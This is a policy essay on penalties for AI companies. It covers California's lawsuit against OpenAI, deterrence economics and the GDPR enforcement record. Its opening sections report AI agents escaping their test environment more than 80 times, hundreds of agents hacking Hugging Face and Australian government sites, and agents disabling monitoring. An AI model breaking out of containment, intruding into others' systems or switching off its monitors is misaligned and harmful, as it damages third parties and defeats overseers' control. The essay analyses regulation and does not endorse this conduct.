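California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026. Around the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

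The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community.

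According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites OpenAI's own count that agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. These escapes included the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, and an intrusion into Australian government websites in June. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

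The attack involved two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Whether a model has been released could determine whether the AI Act applies in Europe, but it matters much less in California, where the two claims concern OpenAI's conduct and statements, whether or not the model was on sale.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation.

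The $2,500 penalty for each violation applies to each defendant, and the suit names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both, the penalties would be $400,000. If each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted as a separate violation by both, the penalties for that attack would be $3.5 million. The claim about misleading statements could bring far larger penalties, because a court might count a violation each time the company made such a statement to a consumer. A million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

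California courts have multiplied small penalties in this way before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of medical implants. Bonta would still have to show that OpenAI's statements about its laboratory were likely to mislead ordinary users, who may never have read them.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to similar failures at other companies may help OpenAI with the public, but it's a weak defence to a claim that the failures were foreseeable.

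The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. The lawsuit may resolve this, because each side can use the court to obtain the other's documents. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the case could lead to fuller disclosure and court-ordered safeguards. Myrow noted that a settlement before trial could keep much of the information private.

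### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Other attorneys general have turned to general law. On 4 August, a group of them wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the group told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who speak up and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. A letter can't force a company to comply, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that it wasn't warned.

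Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and changes to the company's conduct. By November, at least eight states had suits against OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, and many of the suits were about children. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the number of violations could be very large.

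The main federal investigator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. It began investigating AI companies in the summer and sent OpenAI and Anthropic binding demands for documents in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm if a security test in which they instruct agents leads to a real hack.

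The FTC can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that general ban. It can fine a company that breaks an earlier FTC order or one of the agency's specific rules, up to about $53,000 per violation as of 2025. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to recover money through the federal courts. The FTC can still recover money through a slower process when a company breaks one of its rules or acts dishonestly or fraudulently.

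The FTC has no rule on keeping AI agents inside a test environment, so a first case over the break-ins would most likely end in an order, perhaps requiring better safeguards and regular outside assessments. FTC orders commonly last 20 years, and violating one could bring fines. A first case might therefore cost OpenAI or Anthropic little money but leave the company much more exposed to fines in a second case.

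### South Korea, Japan, China and the United Kingdom

Outside the EU and the United States, fines written specifically for AI are small or don't exist.

| | Main AI rules | Maximum AI-specific fine | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Orders to correct or stop a breach |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | None | Government can investigate and give guidance |
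| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023 | None of their own; they refer to other laws | Suspension of a service; fines under privacy law of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | None | Fines under other laws, such as 4% of turnover for data protection and 10% for online safety |

South Korea's fine applies to companies that don't tell users they are dealing with AI, don't appoint a local representative or defy a corrective order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A $20,000 fine would hardly affect a frontier AI company, although the company might not want to be seen defying a government order in a large market.

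China has the least need for large fines because its regulators control who can offer a service. Public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and regulators can suspend the service of a company that refuses to correct a breach. In Britain, large fines come from laws on particular harms, so a company that leaked users' data could face one. Britain has no AI-specific duty to test for dangerous abilities.

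### Can a small penalty be enough?

The best argument for small penalties is that the state laws are mainly meant to make companies disclose information that others can act on. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, describes the approach behind the bill as "trust, but verify". Once a company publishes a safety framework, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. If the framework was misleading, the attorney general can also use the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

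There is some evidence that disclosure can lead to enforcement. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because it had OpenAI's framework and safety report to compare. The State attorneys general (2026) based their letter on "facts already in the public record", and California's complaint uses OpenAI's own report that agents had disabled monitoring inside the company. But SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear how much of the disclosure in this episode the law would have produced.

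The public sees only part of what companies report in California. Companies publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions, but the state exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals. The attorney general can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, so the people who can use these documents are mostly officials.

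A higher penalty for failing to report a serious incident would give companies more reason to be honest, because SB 53 penalizes the failure to report rather than the incident itself. Heavy penalties for accidents could make companies less candid, which is a good reason to be lenient with a company that reports its own. At present, a company that has had a serious incident can weigh a penalty of up to $1 million for hiding it against the chance that reporting it will lead to a lawsuit like Bonta's. SB 53 also protects employees who tell the state, and the risk that one will do so may well do more to keep companies honest than the penalty does.

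Critics think lawmakers gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. In February, just over a month after SB 53 took effect, he had said it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The law already faced a federal attempt to override state AI laws.

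After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security, and to better protect their own systems against the models. Both changes would address what went wrong in July, but neither would raise the $1 million maximum penalty.

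## How large would a penalty have to be to change a company's decision?

To change a company's decision, a penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking the law, after allowing for the chance that the company never pays. It doesn't have to be large relative to the company's revenue. To deter Anthropic from skipping a month of safety tests, a penalty might have to be anywhere from $90 million to almost $20 billion. The range is wide because nobody yet knows how often regulators will catch violations or how much a month's head start is worth.

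### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in a 1968 paper, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

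For a company, the model needs three quantities: the gain from the violation (g), the probability of punishment (p) and the size of the penalty (f). The expected penalty is p × f. A company that cares only about the average outcome complies if

g < p × f

which means that the penalty has to be larger than g ÷ p. If a violation gains a company $10 million and it has a one in ten chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. The probability covers every step from detection to payment, so a regulator that notices every violation but wins only half its cases has a p of 50%.

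Delay makes a penalty cheaper, because the company can use the money in the meantime. If it earns a return of r a year and pays t years later, the penalty has to exceed

(g ÷ p) × (1 + r)^t

Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's junior debt was trading at around 8.5%. At that rate, a five-year wait before the company pays raises the necessary penalty by half. If Anthropic expected to earn 20% a year by spending the money on computing capacity, the penalty would have to be about two and a half times as large as one paid immediately.

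Becker also asked how a government should choose between catching more offenders and punishing them more harshly. Catching them costs money, while a higher fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. If offenders care only about p × f, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. The AI Act similarly limits fines by requiring them to be proportionate.

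People with experience of the courts often say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. Those who dislike risk are deterred more by a larger penalty than by a more certain one. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies may be nearly indifferent to the risk, but a manager whose career depends on one company probably dislikes it.

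### How likely is punishment?

AI laws are too new for there to be data on how often violations are detected. The closest research is on cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices. As with a skipped safety test, most of the evidence of a cartel is inside the companies, which have good reason to hide it.

Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, studied all the cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969. They estimated that a cartel's chance of being detected in any one year was between 12.9% and 13.3%. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, applied the same method to Spanish cases and got 10.7%. Both estimates are based on how long the known cartels lasted, because the longer cartels last, the lower their yearly chance of detection probably is.

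These estimates are upper limits. The data include only cartels that the authorities caught, which were probably the easier ones to catch. The method also can't distinguish a cartel that the authorities broke up from one that fell apart by itself.

A yearly chance of detection can understate the chance that a company is ever caught for a single violation. García-Verdugo and colleagues divide one year's gain by one year's chance of detection, which suits cartels because they make illegal profits every year. A company that skips a test gains once, but the regulator can keep looking. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine under the AI Act, and a 13% chance of detection each year gives about a 50% chance over five years. The 50% figure makes sense if the regulator can still learn of the violation from logs and former employees years later, and the 13% figure makes sense if a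 violation missed at first is unlikely to be found afterwards.

The chance of detection could be higher than for cartels because there are only a few frontier AI companies and thousands of people work at them. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale. But they can't easily tell from the model which tests the company skipped, and regulators have much less practice at detecting violations of AI laws than at finding cartels.

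### What is a month's delay worth?

Suppose the law requires a month of safety tests before Anthropic releases a new model. If Anthropic skipped the tests and launched a month earlier, it would gain the profit it would otherwise lose through the delay.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). That is $6.75 billion a month. Delaying a new model would cost Anthropic far less than this, because it would keep selling its existing models and lose only the new model's extra sales. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion during October, which is worth about $830 million in extra revenue each month. As a rough guess, suppose the new model would add the same amount.

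Not all of the $830 million would be profit. Anthropic told investors that in the third quarter it made $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. That leaves about 41 cents of each dollar of revenue after computing costs, or $340 million of the $830 million. At the company's adjusted operating margin of 11%, which also accounts for costs such as salaries, the gain would be about $90 million. The $340 million estimate is probably closer, because Anthropic would have to pay its staff during the delay anyway. It would also have to pay for much of its computing capacity, so the gain could be more than $340 million unless it found another use for that capacity.

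The company would also recover some of the delayed sales. Customers might postpone a project for a month and then do the same work, and a model that launches late may stay on sale longer. If the company recovered half the sales, the gain from skipping the tests would fall from $340 million to $170 million.

But a delay could cost much more if a rival released a better model first. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus says its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models. If the delay cost Anthropic 5% of a year's revenue, it would lose about $4 billion in sales, or $1.7 billion after computing costs. Executives in a close race are likely to worry more about falling behind a rival than about one month's sales.

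The cost of a delay therefore depends on whether rivals have to wait too. If every company had to test for a month, Anthropic's customers would have less reason to switch. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. A regulator that enforces the law against every company reduces the gain from breaking it, so a smaller penalty is enough.

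The table gives the penalty that would cancel out each gain. The last column uses the 8.5% rate.

| Gain from skipping the tests | Punishment certain | 50% chance | 13% chance | 13% chance, paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $90 million | $180 million | $690 million | $1.0 billion |
| $340 million | $340 million | $680 million | $2.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $13.1 billion | $19.7 billion |

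### Are the current ceilings high enough?

The AI Act's maximum fine for Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 turnover, is about $138 million, or roughly 15 hours of sales at October's run rate. For a company with steady revenue, a 3% fine equals about 11 days of sales, but Anthropic's equals far less because its revenue has grown so fast. If skipping the tests gained Anthropic $340 million, it would profit even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

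The ceiling for a decision in 2027 will be much higher. Someone who attended Anthropic's investor presentation told Reuters that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, while Khaleej Times' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17B last quarter* (2026) gives $100 billion. Anthropic had taken in $33.2 billion by the end of September, so steady growth to either level would bring its 2026 turnover to about $55 billion and the ceiling to about $1.65 billion. That is 12 times the ceiling for 2025, but only five and a half days of sales at a run rate of $110 billion. Anthropic warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply, so it could fall short of these levels.

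A company that skipped its tests in October 2026 should expect the later ceiling to apply, because the Commission could hardly investigate and fine it before the end of the year. If the case lasted until 2028, the ceiling would be based on 2027 turnover, which would make it $3.3 billion if revenue held steady at $110 billion a year. The lag therefore matters most when a regulator acts quickly, which is also when a penalty should deter best.

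For Alphabet, the maximum fine is about $12 billion, because its turnover includes advertising and everything else it sells. That is 87 times Anthropic's maximum on 2025 figures, although investors value Alphabet at only about twice as much as Anthropic. Suppose that delaying a Gemini model by a month would also cost Alphabet $340 million. This is plausible even if Alphabet makes little from selling the model directly, because losing 1% of search revenue for a month would reduce its sales by about $210 million. A 3% chance of paying the maximum fine would then be enough to deter it. But the Commission would struggle to defend a $12 billion fine as proportionate for a violation that saved Alphabet $340 million.

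A state penalty of $1 million has almost no effect on this decision. With a 13% chance of punishment, it would deter only violations worth less than $130,000 to the company. That could still be enough to make the company comply with a duty that costs almost nothing, such as publishing a document it has already written.

The next table shows how likely punishment would have to be for each maximum penalty to deter Anthropic or Alphabet from skipping the tests. "Never" means the gain is larger than the maximum penalty.

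| | Maximum penalty | Gain of $90 million | Gain of $340 million | Gain of $1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 turnover | $138 million | 65% | Never | Never |
| Anthropic, estimated 2026 turnover | $1.65 billion | 5% | 21% | Never |
| Alphabet, 2025 turnover | $12 billion | 0.8% | 3% | 14% |
| Either company, first violation of a state AI law | $1 million | Never | Never | Never |

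These figures assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. If it imposed half, the chance of a fine would have to be twice as high to have the same effect. But a company can face penalties from several governments for the same launch, and their expected values add up.

Any estimate of the fine needed to deter an AI company is less certain than the estimates for cartels. Economists have decades of cartel cases and can measure the gain from market prices, yet they still disagree about whether cartel fines are high enough. Monnier and Combe (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, compared the fines in 64 European Commission decisions with the cartels' illegal gains and found the fines moderate, whatever the probability of detection. John Connor and Robert Lande concluded that fines would have to be about five times as high to deter cartels, according to PYMNTS's *US academics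 say cartel fines must quintuple to become effective*. They reached this result even though they assumed that regulators catch about 30% of cartels, well above most yearly estimates. Allain and colleagues compared fines with one year's gain rather than the gain over a cartel's whole life, and found that between 30% and 80% of the Commission's fines from 2005 to 2012 were large enough.

### Harm larger than the company

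A fine that cancels the company's gain may still be far smaller than the harm. Skipping a test might gain Anthropic $340 million but contribute to a disaster that costs trillions. Economists who follow Becker usually prefer to base penalties on harm, so that a company accounts for the damage to other people.

Penalties based on harm fail in such cases for the same reason damages do. As the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care.

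The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If Anthropic's month of tests reduced the chance of an equally costly AI-assisted pandemic by one in 10,000, the tests would prevent $1.6 billion of harm on average for $340 million, so they would be well worth doing. But Anthropic's owners can't lose more than the whole company, which was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. To them, reducing the chance of losing everything by one in 10,000 is worth $175 million, so they would save money by skipping the tests, even if the courts were certain to hold Anthropic responsible and take everything it had.

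In practice, the courts could collect only a fraction of the company's $1.75 trillion valuation, and victims would have to compete with cloud providers and lenders for its $131.9 billion in cash. The high valuation still gives shareholders more reason to be careful, because they have a lot to lose. The owners of a start-up with an equally dangerous model and $100 million in assets would have very little reason to be careful.

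The judgment-proof problem is much less serious if the law punishes a company for skipping the tests, whether or not a disaster follows. With a 13% chance of punishment, a penalty of $2.6 billion would cancel out the $340 million gain, and Anthropic could pay that. The penalty needed would exceed its cash only if the chance of punishment were below about one in 400. Shavell similarly argued that safety rules are most useful when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it. His argument also weakens the case for saving money on enforcement by catching few offenders and fining them enormously, since a company can't pay more than it has.

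### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's model predicts that any fine, however small, makes a violation less attractive. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found the opposite in a 20-week experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The fine was about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of about $380. The other four centres had no fine, and the six dropped theirs at the start of week 17.

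| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often and had assumed it might be serious. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels, and they remembered this after the centres stopped charging it.

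A state law that caps penalties at $1 million could have a similar effect on a company that had feared something worse. But companies' lawyers knew the possible penalties beforehand, and the attorney general can still sue under older laws that allow much higher total penalties. The parents also knew that the teachers would notice if they came late, whereas a company can hope to hide a violation. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that no parent would be late if the fine were very large.

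Later evidence on small fines is mixed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine. This suggests that the effect of a fine depends on the setting, but it doesn't refute the original result, because people may be more obedient in a survey than in practice. Companies would be less likely to treat fines under an AI law as the price of breaking it if the fines grew with the company's size and the regulator could also take the product off the market.

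### What the model leaves out

A company that breaks the law can lose much more than the fine. Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta (2013) found that the European Commission's antitrust investigations and decisions reduced companies' market value by about 3% to 4.5%. The fines accounted for at most 8.9% of that loss. A 3% fall would take more than $50 billion off Anthropic's value, about 20 times the $2.6 billion penalty in the example.

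But investors in those companies were probably reacting mostly to the end of illegal profits, not to damaged reputations. Research by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues suggests that reputational losses are larger when a company cheats its customers or investors than when it harms strangers. When companies misled their own investors with false accounts, the reputational loss was about 7.5 times the legal penalties (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008). Companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, which left little sign of a reputational loss (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005).

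The worst AI risks fall largely on people who have no dealings with the company, so reputation may offer less protection than companies suggest. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A leak of customers' data would certainly do so, but skipping a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might not, unless something went wrong. In December 2026, OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, months after the Hugging Face attack and weeks after California sued. Nobody knows what the valuation would otherwise have been, but the attack didn't drive investors away.

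Managers have their own reasons to avoid an investigation. Shareholders pay the fine, but managers spend months answering questions, sometimes under oath, and may lose their jobs. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's growth may leave before the company is fined. Ginsburg and Wright (2010) argue from cartel cases that governments should stop relying on ever larger corporate fines and give the individuals responsible more reason to obey the law.

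Surveys suggest that many companies don't calculate the expected penalty as Becker's model assumes. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 US companies about enforcement of environmental law. 89% could recall a penalty against another company, and 63% said they had taken some action in response to such cases. But most were already complying for other reasons, and for them another company's penalty was mainly a reminder to check their own procedures and reassurance that competitors weren't getting away with cheating. Companies have a reason to make themselves look good in such a survey, so actual compliance is probably somewhat lower than they reported.

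The broader evidence gives only weak support for relying on fines. Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) pooled the results of corporate crime studies in a meta-analysis and found no consistent deterrent effect from punishment alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and help with compliance, worked better. Few of the studies involved companies as large or as fast-growing as the frontier AI companies, and the failure of a small fine to deter is weak evidence that a fine of several billion dollars would also fail.

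Directors also have a legal duty that the model doesn't include. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and directors of Delaware companies breach their duties if they knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if the violation is profitable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company also has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. In 1982, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued instead that managers should break economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because they saw the penalty as a measure of how much lawmakers want companies to give up to obey.

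Few boards would openly vote to break a clear law. A company is more likely to interpret an unclear law in a way that lets it launch on time, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing with its own safety framework. The directors' duty to obey the law does little in such a case, because they can say they believed they were obeying it. The size and likelihood of the penalty matter more, since they affect how cautiously the company interprets the law.

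### Other ways to set the maximum fine

A ceiling based on valuation would solve the lag, because share prices reflect the growth investors expect. A ceiling of 1% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first trading day would be $17.5 billion, enough to deter a company that stood to gain $1.7 billion and had a 13% chance of being punished. It would also treat Anthropic and Alphabet more alike. But Anthropic's share price rose 44% between 25 and 30 November 2026, and a fine shouldn't depend that much on which day the regulator chooses. An average over a year would be steadier. Private companies such as OpenAI are harder to value, because their valuations come from occasional deals with investors, and the terms of those deals can make the headline figure misleading.

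Computing spend is closer to the activity that creates the risk. Figures in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* imply that Anthropic spent about $19 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so a ceiling of 10% would be $1.9 billion for that period. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the cost of training the particular model, which would give a lower figure. As training becomes more efficient, that ceiling would fall even though the models could be just as dangerous. Total computing spend avoids this problem but is difficult to measure at Alphabet, where the same data centres also serve search and cloud customers. It could also include computing used for safety tests, which would slightly raise the ceiling for careful companies.

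A fine based on the gain fits Becker's model best. Ginsburg and Wright argue that the total penalty for price-fixing should be just large enough to remove the profit. US criminal law allows courts to fine an offender up to twice the gain or twice the loss. A fine of twice the gain is enough if the chance of punishment is above 50%, but at 13% the fine has to be almost eight times the gain. An order that only makes a company give back its profits deters even less, because the company keeps them whenever nobody catches it.

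The gain is hard to prove. Maes (2026) compares cartel fines based on revenue, overcharges, damages and profits. An economist can estimate an overcharge by comparing prices during and after the cartel. To estimate the gain from skipping a month of tests, the regulator would have to show what Anthropic would have sold if it had launched a month later, and how many customers would have gone to OpenAI in the meantime. The estimates above range from $90 million to $1.7 billion, so the regulator and the company could argue for very different figures. Gain may work better as one factor in setting a fine than as the legal maximum.

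A simpler change would be to keep basing the maximum fine on turnover, but use either the preceding year's turnover or four times the latest quarter's, whichever is higher. After the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's maximum fine under the AI Act would have risen from $138 million to about $2 billion. A 17% chance of a fine that large would cancel out a gain of $340 million. Publicly traded companies already publish quarterly revenue, and regulators could require private ones to provide it. The change wouldn't affect state laws with fixed penalties unless they were first amended to set penalties as a percentage of turnover.

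## Did privacy fines change the large technology companies?

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has let regulators fine companies up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover since May 2018, which makes it an obvious precedent for the AI Act. Large technology companies have slowly changed some of how they handle personal data, but court rulings and orders seem to have influenced them more than the fines, very little of which they have paid.

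### Why so few of the fines have been paid

European regulators imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €4.04 billion of this. The total includes a €746 million fine on Amazon that a court annulled in March 2026. Without that fine, the total is about €6.4 billion.

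By April 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had collected about €20 million in fines. The commission's *Fines* lists 21 paid fines, including €17 million from Facebook and €450,000 from Twitter. The rest came from Irish organizations such as banks, councils and a domestic-violence charity, which paid €1,500. In September, after a new fine on Google, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5% of the total.

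In Ireland, a fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal. If it doesn't, the regulator asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the company then has another 28 days to pay. If it does appeal, the regulator can't collect anything until the appeal is over. According to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*, the companies appealed 13 of 15 decisions, which is unsurprising given the size of the fines and the delay in payment.

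Irish procedure matters so much because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads any cross-border case. Most of the large US companies chose Dublin. The lead regulator sends a draft decision to its counterparts in other countries. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, settles the dispute. This saves companies from answering to dozens of authorities, but it adds a stage to the case and another decision to contest.

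The case of WhatsApp, which Meta owns, shows how long that fight can last. In December 2018, the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp had told users how it shared their data with Facebook. It fined the company €225 million in 2021, after the Board had made it raise the amount. WhatsApp sued the Board, but a lower EU court ruled that the company had no right to sue. In February 2026, the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and sent the case back, as The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reported. More than seven years after the investigation began, the EU courts had decided only that WhatsApp could bring its case. Several other appeals are waiting for a ruling on how the regulators calculated this fine, according to Reuters' *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge US$268 million Irish privacy fine*.

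| Company and subject | Investigation began | Fine | Date of fine | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, informing users | December 2018 | €225 million | August 2021 | Back in the lower EU court since February 2026 |
| Amazon, advertising | 2019 | €746 million | July 2021 | Annulled in March 2026; regulator must reconsider |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | August 2020 | €1.2 billion | May 2023 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
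| TikTok, data transfers to China | September 2021 | €530 million | April 2025 | Court upheld the breaches in June 2026 |
| Google, location data | February 2020 | €403 million | September 2026 | Not payable until a court confirms it |

A company can also go to court before a regulator fines it. In July 2018 a Facebook user complained that Meta had not handed over all his data. The regulator proposed a fine of €360–430 million in a draft decision in October 2025, and Meta sued over the draft. Meta lost in May 2026, nearly eight years after the complaint, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

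Google's €403 million fine came so late that it could hardly have changed the conduct it punished, which dated from May 2018 to February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Google replied that it had greatly changed its practices since 2019, as Journal du Net's *La Commission irlandaise pour la protection des données inflige à Google* reported. The complaints and the investigation may have encouraged those changes, but the amount of the fine can't have, because nobody knew it yet. The fine equals about eight hours of Alphabet's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

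### Unpaid fines and suspended orders

Defenders of this record point out that unpaid fines are still owed. The Irish regulator told The Irish Times that it considered none of its fines uncollectable (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). In Britain, TikTok dropped its appeal against a 2023 fine of £12.7 million over children's data and agreed to pay it in September 2026, according to The News International (*TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026).

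Delay alone also weakens a fine less than the collection figures suggest, and the bigger risk is that the regulator loses the appeal. If no interest builds up during the appeal and Meta can earn 5% a year on the money, waiting until December 2026 has cut the real cost of its €1.2 billion fine by about a sixth.

The Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon had relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use people's personal data without their consent when its interests outweigh theirs, and the court held that this did not justify its targeted advertising. But the court annulled the fine. Paperjam (2026) reports that the regulator had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, and had gone almost automatically from finding a breach to imposing a fine. Timing partly explains the first failure, because the Court of Justice did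 not make clear that fines require fault until December 2023, more than two years after the regulator's decision. The regulator can now do the analysis and fine Amazon again.

The other defence is that a regulator's orders bind a company separately from its fines. Amazon's case partly supports this. By January 2026 Amazon had stopped relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis and was asking users for consent, and the Luxembourg regulator, the CNPD (2026), says that its action brought Amazon into full compliance. The order carried a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay. But a judge partly suspended the decision in December 2021 because the regulator had not told Amazon clearly enough what to do, according to IAPP's *Luxembourg administrative court suspends 746M euro GDPR fine* (2021).

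The TikTok case gives this defence less support. The Irish regulator ordered TikTok to make its data transfers lawful within six months or stop them. In these transfers, staff in China read European users' data remotely. TikTok's side told the court that the order would cost $3 billion, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). That is almost five times the fine, so TikTok had far more reason to fight the order than the fine.

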